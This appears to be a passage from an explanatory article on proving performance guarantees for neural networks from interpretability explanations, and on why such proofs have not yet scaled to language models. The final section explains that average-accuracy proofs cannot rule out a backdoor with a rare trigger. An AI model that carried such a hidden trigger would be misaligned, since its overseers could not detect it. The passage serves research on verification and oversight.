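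Among the shorter proofs, the guarantees were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. This gives researchers a way to test an explanation, because an inaccurate one can't produce a tight guarantee with a short proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes testing explanations this way, using a verifier program that takes a model and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance.

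### Why the proofs have not reached language models

Small unexplained errors add up quickly in a proof. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the matrices that together determine attention in their one-layer network. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the proof had to assume that the errors reinforced one another from matrix to matrix. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. In networks with more layers, they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. They suggest settling for arguments about how errors typically combine, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

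According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since used the method to obtain meaningful bounds for a transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 can equal 2) and for networks trained on more general group operations. Each of these networks is still built for a single mathematical task. A language model with 8 billion weights is about a million times the size of the networks that Gross and colleagues studied.

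*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* argues that the main obstacle to handling larger models is that the proofs are hard to write, and people have so far written them by hand. It suggests deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can describe several layers with one set of features. It leaves open how to turn its analysis of one part of a network's attention into a formal proof.

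Even a much larger proof of this kind might not rule out a backdoor, because it guarantees only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a backdoor might need only one of those errors. To exclude a trigger of 40 random bits, a proof would have to limit failures to fewer than one input in 1.1 trillion.

The method can in principle handle any requirement that can be written as a formula for scoring outputs. Choosing the largest of four numbers is easy to write this way. A rule against flattering the user is harder because it would first need a formal definition of flattery, and a proof would cover only what that definition captured.
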